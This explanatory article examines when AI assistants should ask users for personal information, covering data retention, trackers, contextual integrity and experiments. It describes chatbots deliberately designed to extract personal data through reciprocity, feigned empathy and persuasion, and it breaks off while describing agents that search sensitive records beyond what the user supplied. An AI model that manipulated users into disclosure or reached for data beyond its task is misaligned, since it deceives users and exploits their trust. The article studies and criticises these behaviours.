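# When an AI assistant should ask a user for personal information

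## What it means for an assistant to ask, and where the answer goes

An AI assistant is a program that uses a large language model to answer questions and carry out tasks in conversation. Some, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, serve the general public, while others run inside the apps of shops, banks and clinics. Users tell these assistants a lot without being asked, but an assistant can also request details such as a birth date, a diagnosis, an income or a password. People usually answer because the question comes while they are getting help.

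Suppose a customer asks a shoe shop's assistant how long she has to return a pair she bought online. Before replying, the assistant asks for her full name, email address and date of birth. The shop gives every customer thirty days, so none of these details could change the answer. Now suppose a man asks a general-purpose assistant what to take for a sore knee, and it recommends ibuprofen without asking what other medicines he takes. He is on warfarin, a blood thinner, and taking the two drugs together raises the risk of serious bleeding.

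### What counts as a request

A request is a turn in which the assistant asks for a fact about the user without the user prompting it to. Each fact it asks for is a field, so the shop's assistant made one request with three fields.

A service can learn a fact such as the town where someone lives without the assistant asking. The user may mention it while asking about something else, or the assistant may have it in memory from a chat last month. The service may also work it out in the background. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) lists, among the data the company collects, a general location from the user's device, IP address, or home and work addresses in their Google account. The assistant's own choice of words prompts the disclosure only when it asks "Where do you live?", and developers can train, instruct and test that choice. Unlike silent collection, a question is visible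 to the user, who can decline to answer.

Users already tell chatbots a lot of personal information without being asked. Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 ChatGPT users in the United States, and 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, more so than email or social media posts. Still, nearly half had discussed health with a chatbot, and over a third had discussed their finances.

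### Who is behind the question

A user can't tell from a question who wanted the information, and sometimes nobody did. Training may have given the model a habit of starting with a series of personal questions, because asking for age and location looks thorough. In that case, it is up to the provider, the company that makes and runs the model, to correct the habit.

In other cases the question comes from the operator, the business that deploys the model in its own product. The operator writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user usually cannot see. An instruction such as "get a name and phone number before answering" will make a help desk collect sales contacts before it helps anyone. The shoe shop's three fields could easily have come from a system prompt.

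A connected tool can also require the assistant to ask for personal information. If a clinic's booking software rejects any appointment without a date of birth, the assistant needs one to make the booking. An assistant that operates a web browser for its user may simply relay a form's questions, including optional ones that the website's owner would like people to answer. The assistant cannot change the form, but it can tell the user which questions are optional.

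Tools deserve particular suspicion because third parties often make them. *Tracking Conversations* (Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two earlier audits of OpenAI's GPT ecosystem, in which outside developers attach "Actions" that send data to their own servers. The auditors found Actions that collected data OpenAI prohibits them from collecting, and only 5.8% of Actions disclosed their data collection in a privacy policy. A user who answers ChatGPT's question there may reasonably think OpenAI is asking.

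### The path of one answer

Suppose the assistant in the second exchange does ask about other medicines, and the man replies that he has taken warfarin since a blood clot in March.

His reply first enters the context window, the text that the model reads before it produces each response. As Jazlan and colleagues describe it, the service combines the new message with the system instructions and the chat so far, and sends it all to a model on the provider's servers. The service therefore sends the mention of his clot again with his next message, even if that message is about train times. If the model calls a tool, it can include that detail in the call.

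The provider also stores the conversation, for a period that depends on the company, the settings and sometimes the type of chat. Google deletes Gemini activity after 18 months by default, but users can choose 3 months, 36 months or no automatic deletion. It keeps temporary chats, which stay out of the user's history, for 72 hours.

The assistant may then remember the fact in later conversations. Jazlan and colleagues distinguish saved memories, which the user has asked the chatbot to keep, from reference memories, which the provider's system infers from past chats. Users can view and delete saved memories one by one. The main control for reference memories is an on-off switch, so the man may have trouble finding out whether his warfarin is among them. He may still want the assistant to remember the drug, because it can then warn him next time without asking again.

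People may read the exchange too. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compared the published policies and interfaces of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek as they stood in February 2026, and found that all five providers reserve a right of human access. In September, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) relayed an investigation by the news site 404 Media, which reported that OpenAI contractors rate ChatGPT's replies to real users. The contractors do not see usernames, but above the prompt they can see a summary of the user's memories, which sometimes indicates past uses of the chatbot and where the person may live. A medical detail could therefore conceivably reach a reviewer who is checking a conversation about something else. OpenAI first runs a filter to strip personal information, but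 acknowledges that it can miss uncommon identifiers. Even a detail that identifies nobody by itself, such as a clot in March, might identify the user when combined with a town and an occupation.

Other companies handle human review differently. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, but keeps reviewed chats for up to three years even if the user deletes the originals. Anthropic told reporters that it uses human review for users who turn on the relevant setting, after removing account identifiers. According to Christakis, it can also escalate chats that its safety classifiers flag. Meta told Fortune (2025) that contractors on its personalization projects may see certain personal information.

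The company may also use the answer to train its models. *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI as tools that collect conversations to improve their responses, and all of them have some way to opt out. The terms vary a lot. The table below follows Christakis's comparison of consumer accounts, with Gemini's retention periods taken from Google's October 2026 notice.

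| Service | Training on chats | Effect of opting out | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | On by default | History stays, but one thumbs-up or thumbs-down can release the whole conversation for training | Temporary chats: about 30 days |
| Gemini | On while "Keep activity" is on | The user also loses saved chat history | 18 months by default; reviewed chats up to 3 years |
| Claude | On by default since September 2025 | No stated loss of function | Back-end copies: 30 days with training off, up to 5 years with it on; flagged chats up to 2 years |
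| Grok | On by default | Access stays, but a feedback click can override the choice | Private chats: about 30 days |
| DeepSeek | Policy permits it; default unclear | Policy grants an opt-out without a clear path to it | No clear period for reviewed chats |

Opting out mostly affects future training, since a provider cannot easily remove a conversation from a model already trained on it. It is uncertain how much this matters for one man's prescription. Researchers have extracted long passages of published novels from commercial models, which shows that models memorize some of their training text. But those researchers prompted the models with the opening words of the text, which an attacker looking for a private chat would normally not have. Christakis found few public cases of a mainstream chatbot reproducing an identifiable person's conversation.

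Advertising is a newer use. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing ads for American adults on ChatGPT's Free and Go plans. Personalization is on by default, so past chats and memories may help select the ad. The company excludes sensitive topics and gives advertisers only aggregate figures. Google says it does not use Gemini chats to show ads, and Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of ads.

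### Copies outside the provider

If the man had used a pharmacy chain's assistant, the pharmacy would probably hold its own transcript, perhaps attached to his customer record. Much less is publicly known about this copy. Christakis left business contracts out of his comparison, and Jazlan and colleagues left out chatbots that sit inside other companies' websites. Providers typically do not train on business customers' data unless the business opts in, but that does not restrict how the pharmacy uses its own records. Google's notice describes the same problem on a smaller scale. Gemini users can build and share apps in a feature called Canvas, and an app's creator can see whatever other people enter and save it anywhere.

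Web trackers can also send information from a chat to other companies. Jazlan and colleagues opened accounts on 20 popular chatbots, typed "pregnancy test near me" into each, and recorded everything the browser sent. They searched the traffic for the prompt, the chat's address or identifier, and the account holder's name and email, including encoded and hashed versions. Seventeen of the 20 services sent information to at least one third party. Fifteen sent the chat's address or identifier to advertising, analytics or social media companies. Three (Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn) sent readable text from both the prompt and the reply to Microsoft Clarity, a tool that lets website owners replay a visitor's session. Gemini, Meta AI and Duck.ai contacted no third parties, though Gemini sent data to Google's own analytics service.

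Leaking readable text is more serious than leaking a chat address, because the text reveals everything written in it. A chat address doesn't reveal what anyone wrote, although it lets the recipient link later information to the same conversation. Some services leaked identity separately. Claude and Mistral, for instance, passed the user's name and email to Intercom, the company behind their customer-support widget. The researchers sent one prompt per session in a browser without built-in tracking protection, and their browser recordings could not capture what a company passes on from its own servers. In the seven services that offered a private mode, no third party received content or identity in any private session.

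Finally, other people may obtain the stored chat. Christakis (2026), in Part 2 of *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, describes four ways this can happen: the provider refers it to the police, the state compels its disclosure, an opponent in a lawsuit obtains it, or a thief steals it. In December 2025 a federal court in Manhattan ordered OpenAI to hand over twenty million ChatGPT conversations in a copyright case, overwhelmingly from people with no part in the dispute. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2025) described a warrant that sought a user's other conversations, name, address and payment data based on two known prompts. Reuters' *Your Chats Can Be Used Against You Warn AI Lawyers* (2026) reports that a New York judge refused to let a former chief executive keep his AI chats from prosecutors. Deleting a chat may not help, because the authorities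 can require a provider to preserve it first.

Technical design can limit where a user's answer goes. In May 2026, Meta launched a WhatsApp mode that processes chats with its assistant inside hardware the company cannot see into. For most services, though, not asking for a fact is the surest way to keep it private.

### Three terms from data protection

Data minimization is the principle of collecting only the personal data needed for a stated purpose. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes it a legal duty, and lawyers have worked out in some detail what counts as needed. For an assistant, the principle applies to each piece of information separately. Arranging a delivery, for example, requires an address but not a birth date.

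Under the principle of purpose limitation, a company that collects data for one purpose may not freely reuse it for another. If a wine shop's assistant asks for a birth date to check a buyer's age, the shop cannot simply add the date to its marketing list. As Constantin reports, the EU's Court of Justice held in September 2025 that the duty to inform people applies when a company collects their data, which for a requested fact means when the assistant asks for it.

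Sensitive data are facts whose exposure can do serious harm, such as health, finances, sexuality, religion, identity numbers and passwords. The GDPR's "special categories" include health and religion but not bank balances or passwords. Sensitivity also depends on who receives the fact. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed this idea into a theory of privacy called contextual integrity.

### Over-asking and under-asking

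Over-asking means requesting information that the task does not need, as the shoe shop's assistant did three times in one sentence. Under-asking means failing to request a fact without which the help is wrong or unsafe, as happened with the ibuprofen. An assistant can do both in the same conversation, for example by asking for a patient's full name and postcode but not what medicines he takes. Telling it to ask fewer questions would not fix that, and telling it to be more thorough might only make it ask for his employer too.

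Sometimes the assistant can avoid asking by giving a conditional answer, which covers several cases so the user doesn't have to say which one applies. "If you take a blood thinner, avoid ibuprofen and ask a pharmacist" would have protected the man with the sore knee without creating a record of his clot. Conditional answers work less well when there are many cases to cover, or when the user doesn't know that a tablet he takes is a blood thinner.

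The two errors also become apparent in different ways. A customer who gives a shoe shop her birth date gets her answer and has no reason to complain. Any harm comes later, through a breach or a tracker she never hears about. A bad drug recommendation can hurt someone within days, but the transcript looks like a quick, helpful reply. To find either error, an evaluator has to compare what the assistant asked with what the task required.

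## How people respond when a chatbot asks

People readily answer questions that do nothing for them, and if the chatbot is pleasant enough, they may think those questions were relevant. An answer given without complaint therefore doesn't show that the assistant was right to ask. Judging that means comparing each question with the task, which is harder than counting answers.

### The King's College trial

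The main evidence comes from a randomized trial. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) built twelve chatbots by giving each of three language models four different ways of behaving. The ordinary chatbot just talked with the user and answered questions. The direct chatbot openly asked for personal information at every turn. The user-benefit chatbot did what the user wanted before asking. The reciprocal chatbot also helped first, but added sympathy, short stories about other people's experiences and assurances of confidentiality. It is named after reciprocity, people's tendency to answer one disclosure with another.

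The researchers recruited 600 adults through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They kept 502 after removing people who failed attention checks, barely used their chatbot or gave the same response throughout the survey. Nearly all had used ChatGPT before. Each person talked to one randomly chosen chatbot about any topic they liked, with 40 to 45 people per chatbot. Participants thought the study was about their experience of chatbots and learned its full purpose only afterwards.

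The researchers counted disclosures by running the conversations through NuExtract, a language model that extracts specified facts from text. They searched for 103 kinds of personal information, from names to credit card numbers, and scored each conversation by the number of items found. One researcher also coded 60 conversations by hand, and the results closely matched the software's (a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Every item counts the same, so a hobby adds as much to the score as an income, and false answers count too. People most often disclosed their age, hobbies and country, and less often gave sensitive facts such as health conditions.

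People told the ordinary chatbot almost nothing about themselves. All three data-seeking chatbots collected significantly more personal information. The direct and user-benefit chatbots collected the most, with no significant difference between them, and the reciprocal chatbot collected less than either.

The trial used two sizes of Llama 3 and a small Mistral model, all open models of the 2024 generation and far behind today's assistants. It is still good evidence of how people react when a chatbot asks for personal information, but a poor guide to how often current systems ask. The largest model collected more personal information than the two smaller ones and tended to ask several questions in a row. Its users more often felt it asked for too much, but they did not rate it as riskier.

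### Fewer answers, but truer ones

After the chat, participants rated how risky and trustworthy the chatbot seemed, and whether its questions were excessive, relevant and justified. Earlier privacy research had linked disclosure to relevance and justification. Participants also reported whether they had given false or incomplete information.

Zhan and colleagues then sampled 70 people who admitted giving false data and 70 who said they had told the truth, and compared details such as age and country with the participants' Prolific profiles. They could check 61 cases, and the self-report was accurate in 57. For the 40 people confirmed to have given false data, the last column of the table shows which chatbots they had talked to.

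| Chatbot | Personal data collected | Perceived privacy risk | Confirmed fakers (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Almost none | Low | 3 |
| Direct | Most | High | 16 |
| User-benefit | About as much as direct | High | 17 |
| Reciprocal | Less than direct, more than ordinary | Lowest of the three data-seeking styles | 4 |

Participants trusted the reciprocal chatbot about as much as the ordinary one, and found the two chatbots' questions about equally relevant and justified.

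The paper's abstract calls the social, reciprocal approach the most effective, although the direct and user-benefit chatbots collected significantly more data while asking about equally often. That claim has to rest on accuracy and the lack of alarm, and the paper's limitations section describes the social approach's data as less but more truthful. The published counts don't show which style gathered the most true information, because they mix true and false items, and people who disclosed more to the direct chatbot also had more chances to lie.

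Euronews (2025) reported that people were more likely to share personal information with chatbots that first used empathy or emotional support. That is true compared with an ordinary chatbot, but the article left out that blunt questions drew even more information.

The transcripts help explain the false answers. Participants expressed discomfort with the questions in about a third of conversations with the direct chatbot and a fifth of those with the user-benefit chatbot. One said, "I felt like I was being interrogated." Some gave an age range or a continent, and one gave a name but said it was fictitious. No participant reported discomfort with the reciprocal chatbot, although a few found its stories about other people inauthentic.

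A chatbot can over-ask and under-ask in the same conversation. When one participant was thinking of changing jobs, the user-benefit chatbot asked for a name and age. The participant had expected questions about skills, which would have helped the chatbot suggest openings, and eventually had to repeat the original question. An honest operator has its own reason to avoid questions that seem irrelevant, because they annoy users and fill its records with made-up answers.

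### The comparison with a web form

The researchers later recruited another 50 people and showed them a form instead. It asked them to either provide information for a more personalized chat or skip this step. Anyone who accepted saw optional fields such as age, city, income and religion, followed by an open question. Only 12 of the 50 (24%) disclosed anything, compared with over 90% of participants who used the data-seeking chatbots.

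That comparison is weaker than it looks. The 90% figure covers only two of the nine data-seeking chatbots, which the researchers chose because they had been the most successful. These were the user-benefit and reciprocal versions on the largest model, to which 39 of 40 and 40 of 43 people, respectively, disclosed something. The researchers also recruited the people who saw the form in a separate round, so they did not randomly assign people to a form or a chatbot.

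The paper also compares 6% with more than 80%, but these figures measure different things. The 6% is the share of people who completed every field of the form (three of 50, all of whom gave false information). The chatbot figures, 84% and 88%, are the average share of explicit personal questions that people answered. Someone who filled in all but one field of the form would be excluded from the 6% but would score close to 100% on the measure used for the chatbots.

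Unlike the chatbots, the form also came before any help and had a button for skipping it entirely. The chatbots asked in the middle of a conversation, where declining meant typing a refusal or ignoring the question. It is hard to say how much of the gap each difference caused. But most assistants resemble the chatbots in both respects, so a business that replaces an optional form with a conversation should expect more people to answer, even if it asks for the same things.

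### The "12.5 times" figure

According to King's College London's press release on the trial, *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025), malicious chatbots can get users to reveal up to 12.5 times more personal information. This figure has been repeated more widely than it should be, since the release does not explain the calculation and the figure appears neither in the paper nor in Zhan and colleagues' conference slides (2025).

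The researchers may well have calculated the 12.5-fold figure from their data, but it would be sensitive to small changes in the baseline, because people told the ordinary chatbot so little. It also wouldn't show how much more people disclosed, since a rise from 0.4 items per conversation to 5 and a rise from 2 to 25 are both 12.5-fold increases. The paper supports the plainer statement that the data-seeking chatbots collected significantly more personal information than the ordinary one, which collected almost none.

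### Questions that users did not notice

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the trial. The closest follow-up is *Power of Words*, in which Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots could obtain particular kinds of information without arousing suspicion. In November 2024 they recruited 84 people in China, mostly students, who each had nine conversations about study, work and everyday life. Some chatbots used a single persuasive style throughout, while another adapted its style to the user during the conversation. The comparison chatbot used none of these styles, but it also sought personal information covertly, so the experiment had no neutral chatbot like the one in the King's College trial.

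In the part of the experiment where the chatbots sought one kind of information, even the comparison chatbot obtained some personal detail in 55% of conversations, and the persuasive ones did in 97%. The adaptive chatbot obtained the specific kind it sought in 73%. Information used to prove identity was harder to get, but chatbots that sought it obtained it in 44% of conversations, while those without a specific target never did.

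The study's headline figure, a 205% increase in how often the chatbots obtained the targeted information, is less reliable. It compares a success rate of 61.7% with a baseline of 20.2%, but elsewhere the paper gives the baseline as 32.7%, and the six persuasive chatbots' individual rates average about 57%. By those numbers, persuasion less than doubled the success rate, while the headline figure implies that it tripled. The researchers also did not check whether the answers were true, although participants said afterwards that they had given genuine information.

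The users' ratings matter more here than the exact size of the effect. Participants rated the adaptive chatbot as more usable, trustworthy and satisfying than the comparison chatbot when it had no specific target, and those ratings did not drop significantly when it had one. Many participants saw the questions as a sign of good service. One thought the chatbot was asking for more details to help better, and another found it hard to refuse because the chatbot seemed so enthusiastic. A third gave a phone number for a reminder service that did not exist.

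People would not reveal everything. One participant refused to share a work password because company policy forbade it. In that case, a rule the user already knew may have worked better than a judgment made during the conversation.

### Step-by-step disclosure in everyday use

These experiments used chatbots with hidden aims, but an assistant can lead people to reveal personal information without being designed to. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024) examined 200 ChatGPT conversations from late 2022 and early 2023 in *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*. Users had shared the conversations through a browser extension. In some, people gradually revealed more sensitive information at ChatGPT's request. One user had told it to act as a therapist and responded to each round of advice with more specific details. The researchers deliberately chose many conversations rich in personal data, so their sample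 cannot be used to estimate how common this is.

The researchers also interviewed 19 chatbot users in the summer of 2023. One man had told a chatbot that he missed his dead brother. It asked him to talk about his brother, and he shared many memories. "He wanted to know everything," he said of the chatbot. This may have been exactly what he needed, but a reader of the transcript couldn't conclude that just because he answered, since people in the two experiments answered too.

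Larger samples of conversations suggest that how much people disclose depends on how they relate to the chatbot. In *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), users revealed personal data in more than 35% of turns when they treated ChatGPT as a companion, compared with 18% to 20% when they used it as an adviser or assistant. These figures include facts that users volunteered, so they don't isolate the effect of asking.

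Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, cite experiments on reciprocity that predate today's language models, in which people disclosed more to a chatbot that talked about its own feelings. One possible explanation is that users come to see such a chatbot as a person. If so, reminding them that it is a machine might protect them.

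Cao and colleagues' own interviews make that remedy look doubtful. In 2025 they interviewed 21 Americans who had experienced a chatbot as empathetic. Most did not believe the chatbot could care about them or share their feelings, but they still told it more than they otherwise would have because it was helpful and seemed to understand their situation in depth. Competence can therefore have some of the same effect as warmth. Developers can also train a model to draw out facts that users withhold.

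### What an answer proves

A user's willingness to answer is thus weak evidence that the question was proper. The clearest case is the reciprocal chatbot, which asked for personal data about as often as the direct one, and which researchers had likewise designed to collect it. An operator judging the two by complaints or satisfaction scores would probably have withdrawn the direct chatbot and kept the reciprocal one. The reciprocal chatbot's questions did follow more naturally from what participants had said, so participants were not simply fooled, but a question can follow naturally from a conversation and still be unnecessary.

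Answering a chatbot's question amounts to consent only if the user can refuse fairly easily and has a fair idea of what happens to the answer. The participant who found an enthusiastic chatbot hard to refuse did not meet the first condition, although careful wording can reduce that kind of pressure.

The second condition often fails as well. *Fair Game* interviewed 19 people, 14 of whom had not known that they could keep their ChatGPT conversations out of training. *Hoovered up as a data point* (Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 211 regular chatbot users in the United Kingdom and found that only 7% had opted out. Many of the others wrongly believed that a company could remove their information from a model after training on it.

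Participants in the same survey were generally reluctant to share sensitive information, which makes it harder to read their behavior as indifference. Malki and colleagues warn that people who have given up on protecting their privacy can look as if they don't care about it. Nine of the *Fair Game* interviewees expressed similar resignation, reasoning that their data was already available elsewhere.

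People may also just be concentrating on the task. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) describes a study of ten computer science students who completed chatbot tasks that contained personal details. The students showed little concern for privacy until an on-screen panel pointed out the details. This is only indirect evidence about how people respond to questions, because the details came from the task materials and the chatbot had not asked for them.

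Refusals and false answers are probably better warning signs, since users have little reason to resist a question that obviously helps them. They aren't proof either. One *Fair Game* interviewee wanted financial advice but was uncomfortable telling ChatGPT about his household's income and children, even though those facts would have been relevant. He got a generic answer and gave up.

### Disclosure as a fair trade

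His case also supports the reasonable reply that users may understand that they are giving something up and decide that the help is worth it. Another interviewee said the benefits of ChatGPT required giving something up and called this "a fair game", which gave the study its title. A third pointed out that ChatGPT could not improve her résumé without seeing what was in it. An assistant that refused to ask for such information would be overruling adults about their own interests and often giving them worse help.

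This is right about the résumé, but it fits the data less well as a general account of why people answer. If people were weighing benefits against risks, a chatbot that helped first should have collected more personal information than one that simply asked. Zhan and colleagues predicted this result but did not find it. Their test was imperfect, because the direct chatbot also helped before asking in 54% of its conversations, without being told to. The form presented the choice more clearly, with a stated benefit and an easy way to decline, and 76% of people declined. They may have wanted privacy, or just doubted that a personalized chat was worth the effort.

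People also disclose more than a chatbot needs. In *Disclose with Care* (Li, Xiao and Li, 2026), a chatbot interviewed 188 people about using AI in job interviews. Afterwards, one group could edit their transcripts freely, another could edit with software that flagged identifying details, and a third could not edit. With the software's help, people removed or generalized names, places, dates and affiliations, and their answers remained about as relevant and clear, so those details had added little to the interview. Editing without the software sometimes led people to disclose even more.

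That experiment benefited researchers, so it does not directly show what users need to disclose to get good help for themselves. But some users already withhold personal details that ChatGPT doesn't need for the task. Two of the *Fair Game* interviewees removed personal information from emails before asking ChatGPT to revise them, and put it back afterwards.

Whether an exchange is fair therefore depends on the particular fact and what the user gets for it. The woman with the résumé had to show ChatGPT her work history, but it could have done the same job without her phone number. The shoe shop's customer got nothing in return for her birth date, even if she gave it willingly.

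## Whether a question fits its setting

If a user's willing answer doesn't show that a question was proper, the standard has to come from somewhere else, possibly the setting. People have fairly firm ideas about who may ask them what. A bank may ask about their savings, for example, but a doctor may not. Helen Nissenbaum based contextual integrity, her theory of privacy, on expectations like these.

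### Privacy as appropriate flow

Charles Fried, quoted in Shmatikov's *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, defined privacy as "the control we have over information about ourselves". On this older view, a customer who freely gives a shoe shop her birth date has exercised that control, so her privacy is intact.

Nissenbaum (2004) wrote *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* about public surveillance, such as closed-circuit television and shopper cards. She argued that anyone who gathers information must do so in a way that suits the context, and that anyone who passes it on must follow that context's norms of distribution. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, gives the example of a medical patient, for whom it is appropriate to share details of his physical condition but not his salary.

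Her book *Privacy in Context* (2010) describes a flow of information by five parameters:

- the sender, who passes the information on
- the recipient, who gets it
- the subject, whom it is about
- the type of information
- the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which it passes

The terms on which information is shared can include confidentiality, consent, need, compulsion or payment. A flow of information respects privacy if its sender, recipient, subject, type of information and terms all match the norms of its context. If one of these changes, the flow may breach those norms even if the information is the same.

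The theory of contextual integrity does not presume that sharing personal information is wrong. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) notes that building owners expect tenants to give details of their finances, while coworkers don't ask each other about their salaries. She sees no loss of privacy in the tenants' case, because the flow of information is appropriate. Under her theory, never asking for personal information would therefore not be a merit in an assistant, and it would often defeat the purpose of the setting the assistant worked in.

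### One question in three settings

A question invites a flow of information. It specifies the type of information and whom it is about, and makes the user the sender, but it rarely states who will receive the answer or on what terms. To judge a question, an evaluator has to identify the recipient and the terms, then consider the flow that an honest answer would create. The table does this for "Are you pregnant?"

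| | Pharmacy's assistant | Clothes shop's assistant | Employer's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user wanted | A painkiller for backache | A larger pair of jeans | Her remaining days of leave |
| Sender | Customer | Customer | Employee |
| Subject | Whoever will take the painkiller | Whoever will wear the jeans | Employee |
| Recipient | A pharmacy that advises on medicines | A retailer that also does marketing | An organization that can promote or dismiss her |
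| Type of information | Health | Health | Health |
| Transmission principle | Need, in confidence | Commercial exchange | Pressure, since refusing may look like a yes |
| Does it fit? | Yes | No | No |

An assistant for a pharmacy, a clothes shop or an employer might ask whether a user is pregnant, but the question doesn't suit all three settings, so a list of forbidden topics would get at least one of them wrong. If the pharmacy's assistant couldn't ask, it might recommend ibuprofen, which can harm the baby if taken later in pregnancy. The clothes shop's assistant can ask whether the customer would like to see maternity sizes, which tells it what to show her and lets her say yes if she is shopping for her sister. The employer's question does harm even if the user doesn't answer, because she has to wonder what her silence suggests.

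The employer's assistant could properly ask for a due date if the same employee were applying for maternity leave. The organization and the software would be the same, but she would be doing something different. Nissenbaum warns against thinking of contexts as places, because they consist of roles, activities and purposes. A general-purpose assistant therefore has to judge the setting from what the user is trying to do, since someone might use the same chat window to ask about a prescription in the morning and to study in the afternoon.

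### More than one recipient

The table's row for recipients is too simple. A customer who tells a pharmacist that she is pregnant can see who is listening. If she tells the pharmacy's chatbot instead, she probably still assumes there is only one listener, but her answer may also reach the company that runs the model, its human reviewers and an analytics firm.

When an assistant passes work to other programs, more parties receive the user's information. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) traces a trip booking in which the user talks to one assistant, while her name and travel dates go to a travel agent's program, a hotel's program and a booking system. The user typically knows only about the assistant she talks to, and controls over the other recipients are patchy. In October 2026 the researchers examined the documented settings of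 30 AI products and found that only six let users opt out of human review. Of the 29 products to which the question applied, 14 let users opt out of having their data sold or shared for advertising.

Each recipient of an answer creates a separate flow of information, and each flow has to fit the setting. The pharmacy's question about pregnancy is appropriate when the answer goes only to the pharmacy, but if the page also sends it to an advertising company, the customer has shared it with a recipient she didn't know about. Rewording the question cannot fix that. The pharmacy has to stop sending the answer to the advertising company or, failing that, avoid collecting it, for example by warning every customer about ibuprofen in pregnancy.

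### Questions about someone else

An assistant sometimes asks for facts about someone who isn't in the conversation. Suppose a woman asks how to support her husband, who has just come home from a psychiatric ward, and the assistant asks for his diagnosis. She would be the sender of information whose subject is her husband. He cannot decline, and he may never learn that anyone asked.

The user's consent doesn't settle whether the assistant should ask about the diagnosis, because the diagnosis isn't hers. Whether she should share it depends on why she is sharing it. People generally accept that a wife may describe her husband's illness to a nurse to get him help. Nissenbaum gives the example of people feeling betrayed when a good friend tells others the details of their troubled marriage. So the assistant's question fits while the user is working out how to look after him, but it wouldn't fit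 if she were drafting an email to his boss, even though she could answer it just as easily.

An assistant should sometimes ask about people other than the user. If a parent wants to know how much paracetamol to give a toddler, the assistant should ask for the child's weight. But it should be stricter about asking for identifying details, because the absent person can't withhold them. It can discuss a user's husband's diagnosis without his name, employer or date of birth.

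### A survey of privacy norms for chatbots

In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), Tran and colleagues tried to measure which parts of an information flow matter to chatbot users. Each ChatGPT user they surveyed read 30 short scenarios in which an outside organization received the user's ChatGPT conversations, and rated how appropriate and how concerning each scenario was on a 100-point scale.

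The researchers varied seven details at random:

- the recipient, such as a hospital, an insurer or a big technology company
- the recipient's location
- its purpose
- which conversations it received
- whether the user had consented, had only known about the collection, or had not known
- whether the conversations were anonymous
- whether they still contained identifying details

Only the last three, which concern the terms of the transfer, made a statistically significant difference. Respondents rated a hospital about the same as a technology company, and research about the same as advertising. They disliked nearly all of the transfers, giving them an average appropriateness rating of 37.6.

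Even the significant effects were small. Collecting the data without telling the user lowered appropriateness by about four points compared with asking for consent, and leaving in identifying details lowered it by two. The estimates show almost no difference between asking people for consent and merely informing them (0.4 points, well within the margin of error), so respondents seem to have minded not being told. The paper nevertheless stresses the value of asking in advance.

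This fits poorly with contextual integrity, which implies that the recipient and the type of information should matter too. The researchers suggest that people may object to any sharing of chatbot data, whoever receives it. That seems plausible, because in every scenario an outsider received whole conversations. None involved an assistant asking for a single fact in order to help, so the results don't show that people would feel the same about their pharmacy and their employer asking if they are pregnant. The survey does give operators a reason to tell users where an answer will go.

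### Asking, looking up and inferring

An assistant can often get a fact it needs without asking. The pharmacy's assistant could ask the customer whether she is pregnant, look for an antenatal appointment in her calendar, or guess from the folic acid she bought last week. All three methods give the same recipient the same information about the same person, but on very different terms.

If the assistant asks the customer whether she is pregnant, she knows that the pharmacy wants this information, and she can refuse, correct a misunderstanding or ask why. If it checks her calendar instead, she may not know that it has looked, and it also sees her other appointments. The calendar may also be out of date, and relying on it would be painful for her if the pregnancy had ended.

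People seem reluctant to give assistants this kind of access. Tran and colleagues asked respondents how willing they would be to give access to their data in exchange for more personalized answers, on a scale where 50 is neutral. The average was 63 for past chatbot conversations, but only 35 for search history, 21 for the user's device and 17 for email. Adding a premium subscription worth $200 a month barely changed the answers. These questions were about general access, so people may feel differently about an assistant that opens one email to find a flight number.

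Looking up a fact is clearly better than asking for it when the assistant's organization already holds it for the same purpose. A shop's assistant that can see a signed-in customer's order has no reason to make her type the order number. The lookup sends nothing to anyone new, and asking would waste her time and create a second copy of the number.

Guessing is the hardest of the three for a user to notice or correct. To demonstrate this, Kochar and colleagues built a search assistant and ran eight ordinary searches through it, on topics such as the side effects of metformin (a diabetes drug) and signs of anxiety. None of the searches stated a personal fact, yet the system built a profile covering the user's health, money, housing, mental health and job status. When the user opted out, the system still made the inferences but did not keep them.

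Nissenbaum thinks the crucial question about such inferences is whether the norms for the original data are sufficient for what a company derives from them. They aren't in the folic acid case. A pharmacy needs a record of what it sold, but the customer did not tell it that she was pregnant, and she may have bought the tablets for someone else. Some inferences are harmless. If a user writes in Portuguese, an assistant doesn't need to ask what language they speak.

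### Agents that searched when they could have asked

*GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what can happen when an AI agent looks up a missing fact itself. The agents used a web browser to fill in forms for a user on mock websites for a job application, a product return, a travel booking and medical intake. The user gave the agent a summary containing everything the form required except one item. The agent could find that item only in more sensitive records, such as account pages or insurance documents, which it could open but which the user had not provided for the task. The websites also had optional fields, with notes suggesting that extra details would help.

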